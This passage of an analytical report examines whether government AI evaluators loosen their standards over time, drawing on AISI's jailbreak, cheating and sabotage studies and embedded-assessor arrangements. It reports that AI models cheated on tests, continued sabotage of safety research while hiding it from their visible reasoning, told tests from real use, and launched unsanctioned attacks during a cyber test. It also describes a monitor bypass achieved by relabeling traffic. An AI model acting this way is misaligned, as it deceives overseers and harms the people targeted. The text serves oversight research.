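The US center's leadership problems had a more obvious political cause. In April 2026, the administration removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. The Next Web attributed the removal to his ties to Anthropic, where he had been a researcher. Removing him could be a reasonable precaution against a conflict of interest, but the center kept other staff who had worked for developers, and Transformer reported that the removal was partly due to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic.

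Chris Fall replaced Burns and resigned after about three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, though an official said his appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST only weeks earlier, took over as acting head while keeping that job. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the center still did not have one in November. Such turnover makes it harder for a director to defend an unpopular finding, and it gives each new director less time to learn how earlier models behaved.

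### Closer to the prime minister and the president

AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up that department and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government. The Cabinet Office also took over AI strategy and the adoption of AI across public services (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). A new AI taskforce at the center of government is supposed to promote growth and find opportunities to use AI.

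The move could help AISI get a warning to the prime minister quickly, but it also puts AISI in a department that is trying to increase the use of AI. The old science ministry had a similar conflict because it promoted the industry too, but AISI is now closer to the politicians who would have to explain a bad result. The reorganization also shows that an evaluator with permanent staff can still be moved between departments.

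The US center's move closer to political power was less formal. AP reported in November that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Two former government officials described the arrangement anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics told AP that political leaders might alter or mute findings to help the technology industry, but AP did not report an example of this.

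Others argue, reasonably, that closeness to President Trump could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The center had little influence in June, when the government suspended access to Anthropic's models. Transformer described a struggle among people with access to the president, including his chief of staff, the treasury secretary and several business leaders. A center with direct access to the White House might at least get its test results into that discussion. AISI has also benefited from influence inside the government, and its chief technology officer advises the prime minister.

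Unlike the American center, AISI can still publish its findings, so if British ministers ignored one, a journalist or MP could often read it and ask why. Outsiders would have little chance of discovering that the White House had ignored or rewritten a confidential American assessment. The informal arrangement also leaves it unclear who is responsible for a change. More money would help the center test models but would not solve either problem.

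The EU AI Office also has political superiors, because it is part of the European Commission. The AI Act gives the Office power over developers but does not make its staff independent of the Commission. The Commission enforces the Act while trying to build a stronger European AI industry and negotiating with the American government on trade, so its commissioners could have reasons to delay a case that the Office's technical staff consider urgent.

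### Two risks that need different evidence

Political pressure on the US center is well documented. Officials stopped it from publishing its model assessments, removed one director and kept the testing framework secret. The evidence for informal White House supervision is weaker because it comes from two anonymous former officials. There is much less evidence that developers have influenced the center's findings, although the center depends on them for access and some of its staff used to work for them.

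AISI's dependence on developers is easier to establish than pressure from its own ministers. It has no legal right to developers' models, and some companies withheld them in its first year. The government's partnerships with developers add to the risk. But the most serious interruption in 2026 began with American politicians, and British ministers had little control over it. Nobody has documented a case in which developers or British ministers made AISI change a finding.

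The EU has reduced the risk that its evaluator, the AI Office, will depend on developers by giving it legal powers over them. The Office clearly depends on political leaders because it is part of the Commission, but there is little public evidence yet of how they use that control. A developer's influence would be most visible in disputes over access or in changes between private and public reports. Political influence might appear in an investigation that is delayed or dropped without explanation, even when the developer had handed over everything the Office requested.

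## Has a government AI evaluator already drifted?

An evaluator can face pressure for years without yielding, so the best evidence of drift is what it published and did as the models changed. Only AISI has a public record long enough to examine closely. The US center has stopped publishing most of its assessments, and the EU AI Office has had its full powers for only a few months.

### A jailbreak in every system

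The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first test results in May 2024, covering five models that people were already using. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* reported that all the models tested were "highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks". Staff attacked four of them, and each complied with almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts. One model complied with up to 28% of the questions in one set without any attack. In AISI's *Fourth progress report*, published the same day, the institute's chair called the tests a baseline exercise and drew attention to the same weakness.

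By December 2025, AISI's emphasis had changed. It still reported a universal jailbreak in every system, but it introduced the subject in its trends report by saying that safeguards were improving. The main figure was now the time an expert needed to break a model, which was 10 minutes for one system and over seven hours for a later one.

AISI had compared just two systems, not necessarily from the same developer, but others described the finding more positively as they repeated it. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* acknowledged that every system was still vulnerable, but added that "huge strides are being made" and described a 40-fold improvement "between model generations". Computer Weekly then reported an increase "across multiple model generations".

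Evaluators have good reason to measure how long a system takes to break. If every system fails, a pass-or-fail test can't distinguish a model that anyone can break from one that takes a specialist all day. Testing laboratories rate safes similarly, by how many minutes they resist a burglar's tools.

In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI attributed the improvement to developers' engineering work. On the new measure, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in robustness, so more capable models were not much harder to break. A developer that cut back on that engineering work could therefore release a more capable model with weaker safeguards.

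But nobody said in advance how many hours would be enough. The better-defended model was still jailbroken after about one working day, and once an expert has found a jailbreak, other people may be able to copy it until the developer blocks it. NASA's engineers also had a precise measure of the seal damage, and the discussion moved from why the seals were burning at all to whether the burns were too deep.

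In December 2025, AISI noted that some recent systems were still vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks. AISI had made this vulnerability a headline finding in May 2024, but now mentioned it as a detail in a passage about uneven progress.

The change also means that the first models can't be compared with later ones unless they are tested again. The 2024 tests measured how often models complied with harmful questions, while the later ones measured how long an expert took to break a model's safeguards. That time also depends on how much the expert knows. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* explains that Anthropic and OpenAI had shared non-public tools and details of their safeguards. If a developer shared less next time, its model would probably take longer to break without being any safer.

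Expert hours may already be going out of date as a measure. *Updates on AISI's work* lists an automated technique from February 2026 that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. AISI also kept finding universal jailbreaks by other means. The security company Penligent reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 credits AISI with finding universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch.

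Developers often compare a new model with their previous one. In September, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also checked Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. That is a steadier baseline, but a model that resists all the old attacks can still be vulnerable to a new one.

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to break each one. It found that an attacker could break Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. FAR.AI also published a fixed minimum standard for safeguards, which a model can fail even if it is better than its predecessor. However, FAR.AI built the standard entirely from defenses that developers already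 use, so it may fall short of what the public needs.

AISI seems to have adopted a better measure without deciding what result would be good enough. It kept reporting that every system could be broken, though it could easily have stopped if staff had come to see the fault as unimportant. The clearest softening was in the government's press release.

### Cheating and sabotage

AISI has only recently begun to publish rates of misbehavior, so there is little history to check for a change of criterion. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, covers five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. All five tried to cheat on its cyber tests in some runs without being prompted. AISI used an automated monitor to find the attempts and treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety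 institute tried to cheat* gives the rates, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports a sample of 475 runs per model.

Three months earlier, AISI had worked with Anthropic to test whether four Claude models would sabotage AI safety research while helping with it. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports that no model sabotaged the research unprompted in any of 297 scenarios. A second test placed each model in a task where sabotage was already under way and measured how often the model actively continued it.

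These were the results of the cheating study and the second sabotage test. A dash means that the study did not include the model.

| Model | Tried to cheat | Continued sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 7% |

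The cheating rates don't show steady escalation. OpenAI's three models cheated in about 67, 54 and 60 of their 475 runs, and differences that small could easily be chance. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and concluded that how a developer trains a model matters a great deal.

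Mythos Preview had the lowest cheating rate and the highest rate of continued sabotage. AISI published both results, although an evaluator that wanted to reassure people could have truthfully published only the first. AISI also reported that Mythos Preview's visible work hid the sabotage it was reasoning about in 65% of the relevant cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Neither study used a fixed limit. AISI compared the cheating rates with one another and with the models' capabilities, and the sabotage results with those of earlier Claude models. If Mythos Preview's successor continued sabotage 9% of the time, AISI could accurately call that a small increase. But anyone could see from the published rates that it was three times the rate for Opus 4.6.

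AISI warned that the consequences of cheating could get worse even if the rate stayed flat, because more capable models may cheat in more damaging and harder-to-detect ways. This warning is close to the opposite of normalization. AISI also observed that frontier models had cheated for more than a year and that training them to stop might not be easy. That is probably true, but staff who had begun to accept the problem might write the same thing.

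The sabotage work includes a comparison over time. In November 2025, AISI published results for three older Claude models. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found no confirmed sabotage in that round, but Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help with safety research. By April, refusals had almost disappeared in Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. AISI had expanded and improved its scenarios between the two rounds, which could explain some of the change. It set up the second test more carefully, running it on two older models as well as the two new ones so the results had a baseline.

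AISI found no sabotage in 297 scenarios, which by the rule of three puts the upper bound on the rate at about 1%. This bound assumes that the scenarios are a fair sample of real work and that the models behave as they would when nobody is testing them. The second assumption is doubtful, because all four models could reliably tell AISI's scenarios from real use when asked. AISI said it could not rule out that this had affected their behavior.

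The zero also depended on human judgment. An automated grader flagged some transcripts as sabotage, but staff reviewed them and decided the grader was wrong each time. They may well have been right, but a standard could easily slip during such a review because staff are deciding whether suspicious behavior is innocent. An outsider sees only the final zero.

AI companies set part of the criterion AISI uses. In December 2025, AISI wrote that it assesses chemical and biological capabilities relative to the companies' own risk thresholds. If a company raised its threshold, a model that would have crossed the old one might fall below the new one, and AISI's finding would be milder although nobody at AISI had become more lenient.

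### Findings that stayed private

The US government had withheld a major study before the June 2026 order that stopped the center's reports. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days at a security conference in Virginia looking for weaknesses in several AI systems, including Meta's Llama. NIST ran the exercise with the company Humane Intelligence, through a program separate from the US center. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the researchers found 139 new ways around safeguards, but the completed report never came out.

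People familiar with the study told Wired that officials held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. If that account is right, officials softened their reporting before anyone ordered them to, much as the evaluator in the access model does when it acts on its own guess about retaliation. But one participant suspected the problem was political opposition to the diversity topics in the exercise. The administration's AI plan also later called for this kind of testing.

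A former NIST employee said that releasing similar studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden. This suggests that the reluctance to publish began before the change of administration. But showing drift would require evidence that NIST had once published such findings more freely.

The US center has published on both American and Chinese models, but not evenly over time. In late 2024, the center and AISI released joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In AISI's list, their next joint report on a single model is the July 2026 assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which appeared a month after the administration halted the center's publications.

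This looks like a double standard, since the public learned about a Chinese model's abilities while assessments of new American ones stayed private. But there was a reasonable case for publishing the Kimi K3 results, because the model was about to become open-weight. Three joint reports are too few to establish a pattern, and AISI's list leaves out what the center published alone. The order was too sudden to count as drift, but if it lasts, officials and journalists may stop expecting reports on American models.

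AISI has generally become more open. In May 2024, it identified models only by colors, such as Red and Purple, and its 2025 trends report didn't name models either. In 2026, it named the models that cheated, the model that most often continued sabotage, and the model that attempted unsanctioned attacks. If AISI were softening its reports to please developers, it would probably have kept the models anonymous.

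AISI's published results on misbehavior still cover few developers. The cheating study covered only OpenAI and Anthropic, and the sabotage tests covered only Anthropic. AISI has praised both companies for giving it deep access, so the public may know most about the developers that cooperate most. A less helpful company could have worse models and attract less criticism. The two models that FAR.AI broke cheaply in its tests came from xAI and Google.

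AISI has also been slow to answer Parliament. In a September 2026 letter to its director, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that AISI had left a July meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date when MPs would be away. But AISI gave evidence in October, and it had spent part of the summer dealing with its own emergency.

### The incident at AISI

That emergency began on July 25, 2026, four days after AISI published its cheating results. During a cyber test, AI agents began taking unsanctioned action against real people and organizations on the internet. AISI counted 19 instances across 122 attempts at two challenges, according to its technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026). The actions failed, and AISI knew of no harm.

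AISI had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure what a capable attacker could do with them. Its security monitoring flagged the activity on the morning of July 28, about three days after it began.

AISI had already had a warning from an earlier test, described in its cheating study, in which a model's attempt to cheat set off a security alert. Nobody was hurt and no information leaked, and AISI tightened its security. Staff may have seen so much harmless cheating that they underestimated what might happen next, as people did after near-misses in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments. They may also have lacked the tools to watch long tests as they ran. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

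AISI's response afterward is much easier to judge. It disclosed the incident by August 5 and planned to actively monitor future tests. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* quotes AISI's view that this case and others at OpenAI and Anthropic pointed to "a shift in the risk landscape". In September, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra for unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, and in October it published its security changes and an investigation into why Mythos 5 had attempted such an attack. AISI gave its incident a higher priority, unlike NASA, which gave a large foam strike on a shuttle booster in 2002 a lower priority than earlier foam losses.

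### A letter to the prime minister

The strongest evidence against drift is a letter that AISI's directors sent to Andy Burnham on November 29, 2026. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and saw "no reliable evidence" that these techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. They also believed, though with high uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

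An institute that had come to accept these faults would probably not send such a letter. De Zoete and Burnikell also treated the lack of good evidence that the techniques would work as a reason for concern, without waiting for proof that they would fail. The regulators of Davis-Besse and the 737 MAX had failed to place the burden of proof this way.

The letter's tone is much more worried than the trends report's 11 months earlier, but the two mostly address different problems. The report's good news was about safeguards against misuse by people, while the letter was also about keeping control of AI systems that may soon help build their successors. AISI could believe, without contradiction, that jailbreaks had become harder and that control was becoming more difficult.

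The warning seems to have had an immediate effect. Burnham quoted it to a committee of senior MPs the next day, and Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that he based his comments on AISI's research. He called for countries to agree that humans must always retain control of AI. That is a serious response, but it did not yet require developers to do anything.

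The letter was also convenient for Burnham. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before its date, and he wanted an agreement on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) on the afternoon the letter came out. Political pressure can make an evaluator sound more alarmed as well as less. A frightening assessment helped Burnham's case, so the letter isn't evidence that AISI would be as frank about unwelcome findings.

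It is also easier to criticize safety techniques in general than one company's product. AISI has also criticized individual products, most clearly GPT-6 Astra. But a more direct example of an evaluator challenging a developer's own safety case comes from outside government.

### METR's verdict on Anthropic

In October 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against people's intentions was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

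METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. So METR agreed that the risk was low but rejected much of the support for that conclusion. Readers wouldn't have learned of these objections if METR had reported only whether the risk was low.

METR depends on Anthropic for access at least as much as AISI does. Five days before the review, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's reports. In the access model, such terms make a harsh finding harder for the developer to suppress, although Anthropic could presumably still end the arrangement.

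This is good evidence that an evaluator can depend on a developer and still criticize it by name. It doesn't show that dependence has no effect, because outsiders don't know what METR would have written with guaranteed access. The review also gives a public verdict on a developer's risk report, which AISI rarely does. AISI's publications mostly report how models performed, and its list of work up to late October includes no comparable verdict. AISI may give such verdicts privately to developers or ministers.

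### What outsiders can't check

Private evidence can change an evaluator's conclusions. Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its risk report, and after seeing them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could not have discovered this. AISI also sees evidence it can't publish, so its published findings could be milder than its private ones, and the gap could have grown since 2024 without anyone outside noticing.

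The missing thresholds, which MPs put first among the gaps they found, are an even greater obstacle. Suppose that in 2024 AISI's staff would have urged a developer to delay a model that cheated in 5% of runs, but by 2026 they would accept 12%. That would be a serious drift, yet the public record could look the same if they had never had such a limit and simply reported whatever they found.

Part of the difficulty is scientific. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Developers' test results are hard to interpret because training may simply have taught the models to do well on the tests. An evaluator may therefore have good reason to revise its criteria often.

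Outsiders cannot tell whether AISI's criterion has drifted, because it has published no thresholds and has withheld some findings. AISI may hold some of the missing evidence in the draft reports that staff wrote before each model arrived. Staff could use those drafts to check which results worried them then and whether the same results would worry them now.

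## What would keep an evaluator's standard from moving?

Publishing thresholds would be a cheap remedy for drift of criterion. But an evaluator could keep its thresholds fixed and still test less thoroughly, describe its findings more gently or stop following them up, so it would need other safeguards too:

| Safeguard | Drift it mainly addresses | Nearest example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Published thresholds | criterion | developers' own safety frameworks |
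| Legal access to models | measurement, reporting | EU AI Office |
| Protected right to publish | reporting | METR's terms with Anthropic |
| Assessors inside the company | measurement | METR at Anthropic, four groups at OpenAI |
| Rotation of staff | criterion | none known |
| A second evaluator | measurement, criterion | METR, which tests some of the same developers' models as AISI |
| Neutral payment and assignment | reporting | none for private evaluators |
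| A separate investigator | response | an outside investigation at OpenAI in summer 2026 |

### Thresholds that outsiders can read

A 5% limit on how often models delete checks is useful only if the evaluator also states which tasks it uses, what counts as a violation, what it will do if a model exceeds the limit, and how the limit can change. If staff later decided 8% was more sensible, they would publish their reasons and report the next few models against both figures. Readers could then see that a model at 7% had passed but would have failed under the old limit.

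Stated thresholds give outsiders something to dispute. Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for the risks of automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed that threshold. If Anthropic had promised only to keep the risk low, the company and METR would have appeared to agree. However, even with extensive private data, METR could not say for certain whether the models had crossed the threshold.

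A written limit can also move, as NASA's limit on seal damage did, but if the limit is public, outsiders can at least trace the change. Secret thresholds are therefore much less useful. Under the June executive order, the director of the National Security Agency helps set a classified cyber threshold and also decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes this arrangement because nobody outside can catch errors, and the same secrecy would also hide a gradual loosening of the threshold.

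Fixed thresholds can quickly become obsolete in AI. A limit based on a score on last year's tasks may be meaningless once every model solves them all. Limits on harm should last longer. A government that will tolerate three extra serious cyberattacks a year can keep that limit while its evaluator replaces the tests, as long as staff run the old and new tests on some of the same models. Thresholds could also expire, so that someone has to renew or change them in public. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that leading developers release a model about every two months. At that rate, even a yearly review would come only once every six models.

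The evaluator can publish the limit and the method but keep the exact tasks secret, so that developers can't train their models to pass.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators record their question, methods and required evidence before testing begins, and justify any later change. Their reports would separate the results of planned tests from exploratory findings. AISI already writes such plans, at least in part, so with little extra work it could give them to an outside body and publish them a year or two later.

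### A legal right to the model

In the access model, q is the chance that publishing ends the evaluator's access. A legal right to access the developer's next model brings q close to zero, but only the EU AI Office has such a right. Legal access can also protect measurement if the law guarantees enough time for testing.

A legal right to request data doesn't guarantee good evidence. Kalkar and colleagues report that Michigan's auditor general asked the state unemployment agency for data from an automated system. The agency, which relied on the system's outside developer to answer such requests, failed to supply credible, complete and timely data, and this delayed later audits. An AI developer could similarly obey the law while giving late or incomplete answers.

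Under the proposal, a developer that objects to a request would have to suggest an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision if the two sides still disagreed. The evaluator could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. This matters because a report that lists only what testers found makes a secretive developer look safer than an open one.

Three proposals in Congress, none yet law, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so they could hardly refuse to let the regulator test it. But officials would have to defend each approval, and the need to defend past decisions seems to have made regulators slower to admit a problem at Davis-Besse and Fukushima.

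The July version of the FRONTIER AI Act would have had private organizations, licensed by the Commerce Department, assess the largest developers every six months. Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards but would let the government block a dangerous model. Without a written standard, officials would have to decide case by case what counts as dangerous, and each decision would probably influence the next, as happened at NASA.

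Lawmakers can also set the threshold for action too high. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only on a finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", such as an attack that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. This threshold is clear, but it requires the evaluator to prove danger instead of requiring the developer to prove safety.

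Legal powers may also end the informal cooperation that AISI needs to get helpful-only models, internal results and frank conversations. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that developers are cautious partly because documents given to an evaluator can end up in court, as happened to a consultant's report on a data breach at the bank Capital One.

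The best evidence that powers and cooperation can coexist comes from the Australian nursing homes, where inspectors had both. Another partial answer comes from American aviation, where pilots have been able since the 1970s to report safety problems in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The FAA generally doesn't penalize an unintentional violation that a pilot reports promptly. An AI regulator could offer similar leniency to developers that disclose faults early.

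Deep access also creates security risks. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts for RUSI, a British defense think tank. Their paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, lists risks including model theft, stolen credentials and access that continues after the work is over. Google supported the project, which covered only private evaluators. But a government institute with deep access to every leading model would be an obvious target for spies, so developers have legitimate reasons to insist on controls.

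### A protected right to publish

The US center published assessments of models until officials told it to stop. A law could have made stopping it harder by requiring the center to publish its main findings within, say, 90 days and to tell readers if anything was removed. No government AI evaluator is known to have such protection. METR has a version of it by agreement, and its recent work is a good test of how much such an agreement achieves.

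METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic used that right to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

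Readers therefore know what METR concluded and roughly what is missing, but they can't check the reasoning. METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. If it gradually came to prefer the more comfortable ones, the public report would look much the same. Nothing suggests this has happened, but the right to mention redactions protects against suppression much better than against this kind of drift.

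Charnock and colleagues recommend giving developers only a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and having evaluators say whether the redactions affect their conclusions. Someone also needs to see the full text. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body receive the complete findings, including the confidential parts, while the public gets a shorter statement. That body could compare the private and public versions over several years. A parliamentary committee with security clearance could do the same for AISI.

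Even with a protected right to publish, AISI would have to leave out details that could help attackers. Developers might also share less if they knew AISI had to publish, which is another reason to combine this safeguard with legal access.

### Assessors inside the company

Most outside testers have worked with a nearly finished model over the internet. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught OpenAI's models breaking out of a test and attacking the AI company Hugging Face, because this happened much earlier in development. An assessor who works in the developer's offices can also see whether the company's own alarms work and whether anyone responds to them.

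METR tried this first, in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents. Charnock and colleagues describe one flaw METR found. The system checked only traffic labeled as coming from Anthropic's coding tool, so changing a single setting relabeled an agent's activity and let it avoid monitoring. METR thought the flaw would have been very hard to spot without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

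The arrangements grew quickly in the fall. In October, Anthropic provided equipment and workspace for the six METR staff, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors.

OpenAI's terms are tighter. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site to review how well the company's internal tests capture behavior such as deception and cheating. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for models that try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn what Apollo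 couldn't examine.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised assessors "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but concluded that OpenAI had not met the commitment. Within two months of the promise, OpenAI was offering less than it had promised, which shows how weak a voluntary arrangement can be. The SAFE AI Act, the third of the congressional proposals, would place government evaluators inside AI companies by law. It is only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. A leading developer might release nine more models in that time.

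Embedded staff may come to identify with their hosts because they eat lunch with the people whose work they judge. METR's record at Anthropic is reassuring so far, since METR had published two critical reviews by early November. But those reviews came too early to show how a year or two in the same office affects embedded staff.

Kalkar and colleagues worry instead that the public will come to accept evaluation on the company's terms as normal. Even an assessor with perfect judgment can work only on the questions that the agreement allows. This seems right, and is a reason to keep some evaluators outside the company. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the embedded team's coworkers outside the company should periodically review the team's findings. This would take few resources, and would help most if the reviewers read the evidence before hearing the team's interpretation.

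### Moving people before they get used to it

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each American nuclear plant. It has long limited them to about seven years at one site, so they don't grow too close to the people who run it. The limit is sensible, but it didn't prevent the missed warnings at Davis-Besse.

Accountants have studied rotation much more closely. A 2002 law requires the lead partner on an American public company's audit to step aside after five years. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021), in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, used data from the US audit regulator and found no evidence that audits got worse on average the longer a partner stayed. They also found little benefit from the new partner's fresh look. Audit teams worked longer hours for lower fees early in a partner's term, which suggests that it is expensive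 to replace someone who knows the company.

Chinese data are more favorable to rotation. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, counted how often auditors made companies correct their accounts before publication. Corrections were more common in a departing partner's last year and in the successor's first. The departing partners may have become stricter because they knew someone else would soon look at their work. An AI evaluator could get some of that benefit simply by telling staff that a newcomer will review their old decisions.

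These results conflict with the FDA study, in which inspectors' findings became much less informative on return visits. This may be because audit partners work in large teams, follow detailed standards and can be sued, while an FDA inspector has more freedom to decide what to look at. An AI tester reading transcripts for misbehavior is probably closer to the FDA inspector, but nobody has studied AI testers directly.

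In the factory study, experience of the job helped auditors but familiarity with a site did not. This suggests that an AI evaluator should move its staff between developers and try to keep them in the institute. Suppose four people test one developer's models, and every six months one of them moves to another developer and is replaced. Each person stays for two years, and three of the four always have at least six months' experience with that developer. If the developer releases a model every two months, each person still tests about 12 models in two years, compared with about 42 under a seven-year limit like the NRC's.

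An institute could also use newcomers to check its standard. A newcomer could score a set of old and new transcripts blind, before colleagues explain what is normal for a developer's models. A large gap between the newcomer's scores and the team's would be worth investigating, although the newcomer would sometimes be wrong.

Rotation is harder for a small body like the US center, which may have only one specialist in a subject. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that rotation reduces continuity. They also suggest cooling-off periods, so that evaluators can't immediately join a company they have assessed. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year. OpenAI's protocol for its assessors also covers conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. These rules make recruitment harder, and there is little evidence from state bank examiners that the prospect of a job in finance makes people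 lenient. There is better evidence that familiarity does, and rotation addresses that.

### A second opinion

Researchers would have found it much harder to show that state bank examiners were lenient if a second examiner hadn't reviewed the same banks. A bias that affects all of one evaluator's results equally can't be detected from those results alone. Two evaluators that test the same model without seeing each other's drafts can find out whether they disagree, and if the gap grows over several models, at least one evaluator's standard has moved.

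Separate testing can also help estimate what both evaluators missed. Suppose one finds 20 faults in a model, the other finds 15, and 10 faults are on both lists. The second evaluator found 10 of the first one's 20, so it seems to catch about half of all faults. If its 15 are half the total, there are about 30 faults:

20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

The two lists contain 25 different faults, so about five remain undiscovered. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. The method works only if the evaluators search independently. If they use similar tests, they will tend to find the same faults and miss the same ones, and the estimate will be too low.

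A serious problem in AI is that the pool of evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' own staff. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that shared networks and ideas could produce a "monoculture". The British and American evaluators have usually published joint assessments, which saves effort but gives readers one opinion instead of two. METR offers more independent checks on some developers, though it has its own ties to them.

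The United States could also use one of its federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as an evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists suggests having these centers assess models under the June executive order, because their agreements restrict outside work and they don't rely on developers for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. But the centers depend on the Defense Department, so they would be better protected from developers than from political pressure.

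Having several evaluators could make matters worse if developers can choose the mildest. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that wanted a top rating for risky securities could go to another rating agency if the first one refused. The rules matter more than the number of evaluators. Suppose two evaluators each have a 70% chance of independently finding a serious fault. If the developer can publish only the milder report, the public learns of the fault only when both evaluators find it, which happens 49% of the time. If both reports must be published, the public learns of it 91% of the time.

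### Who chooses and pays the evaluator?

Kalkar and colleagues want to take that choice away from developers. They propose private "independent verification organizations", which would check AI systems against set requirements. One public or nonprofit body would decide which organizations qualified. A separately governed fund would collect compulsory fees from AI companies, assign an evaluator to each job and pay it as it completed agreed stages of the work. The company could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it could not pick a replacement.

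The proposal also includes repeat checks, and the Gujarat trial is good evidence for combining these with neutral assignment and payment. The oversight body would examine a random sample of evaluations, along with the most important ones and any that drew credible complaints. The fund would keep a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block a repeat. Evaluators would get no bonus for finding more faults, which avoids the problem in Bova and colleagues' model, where paying only for bad news discouraged good testing.

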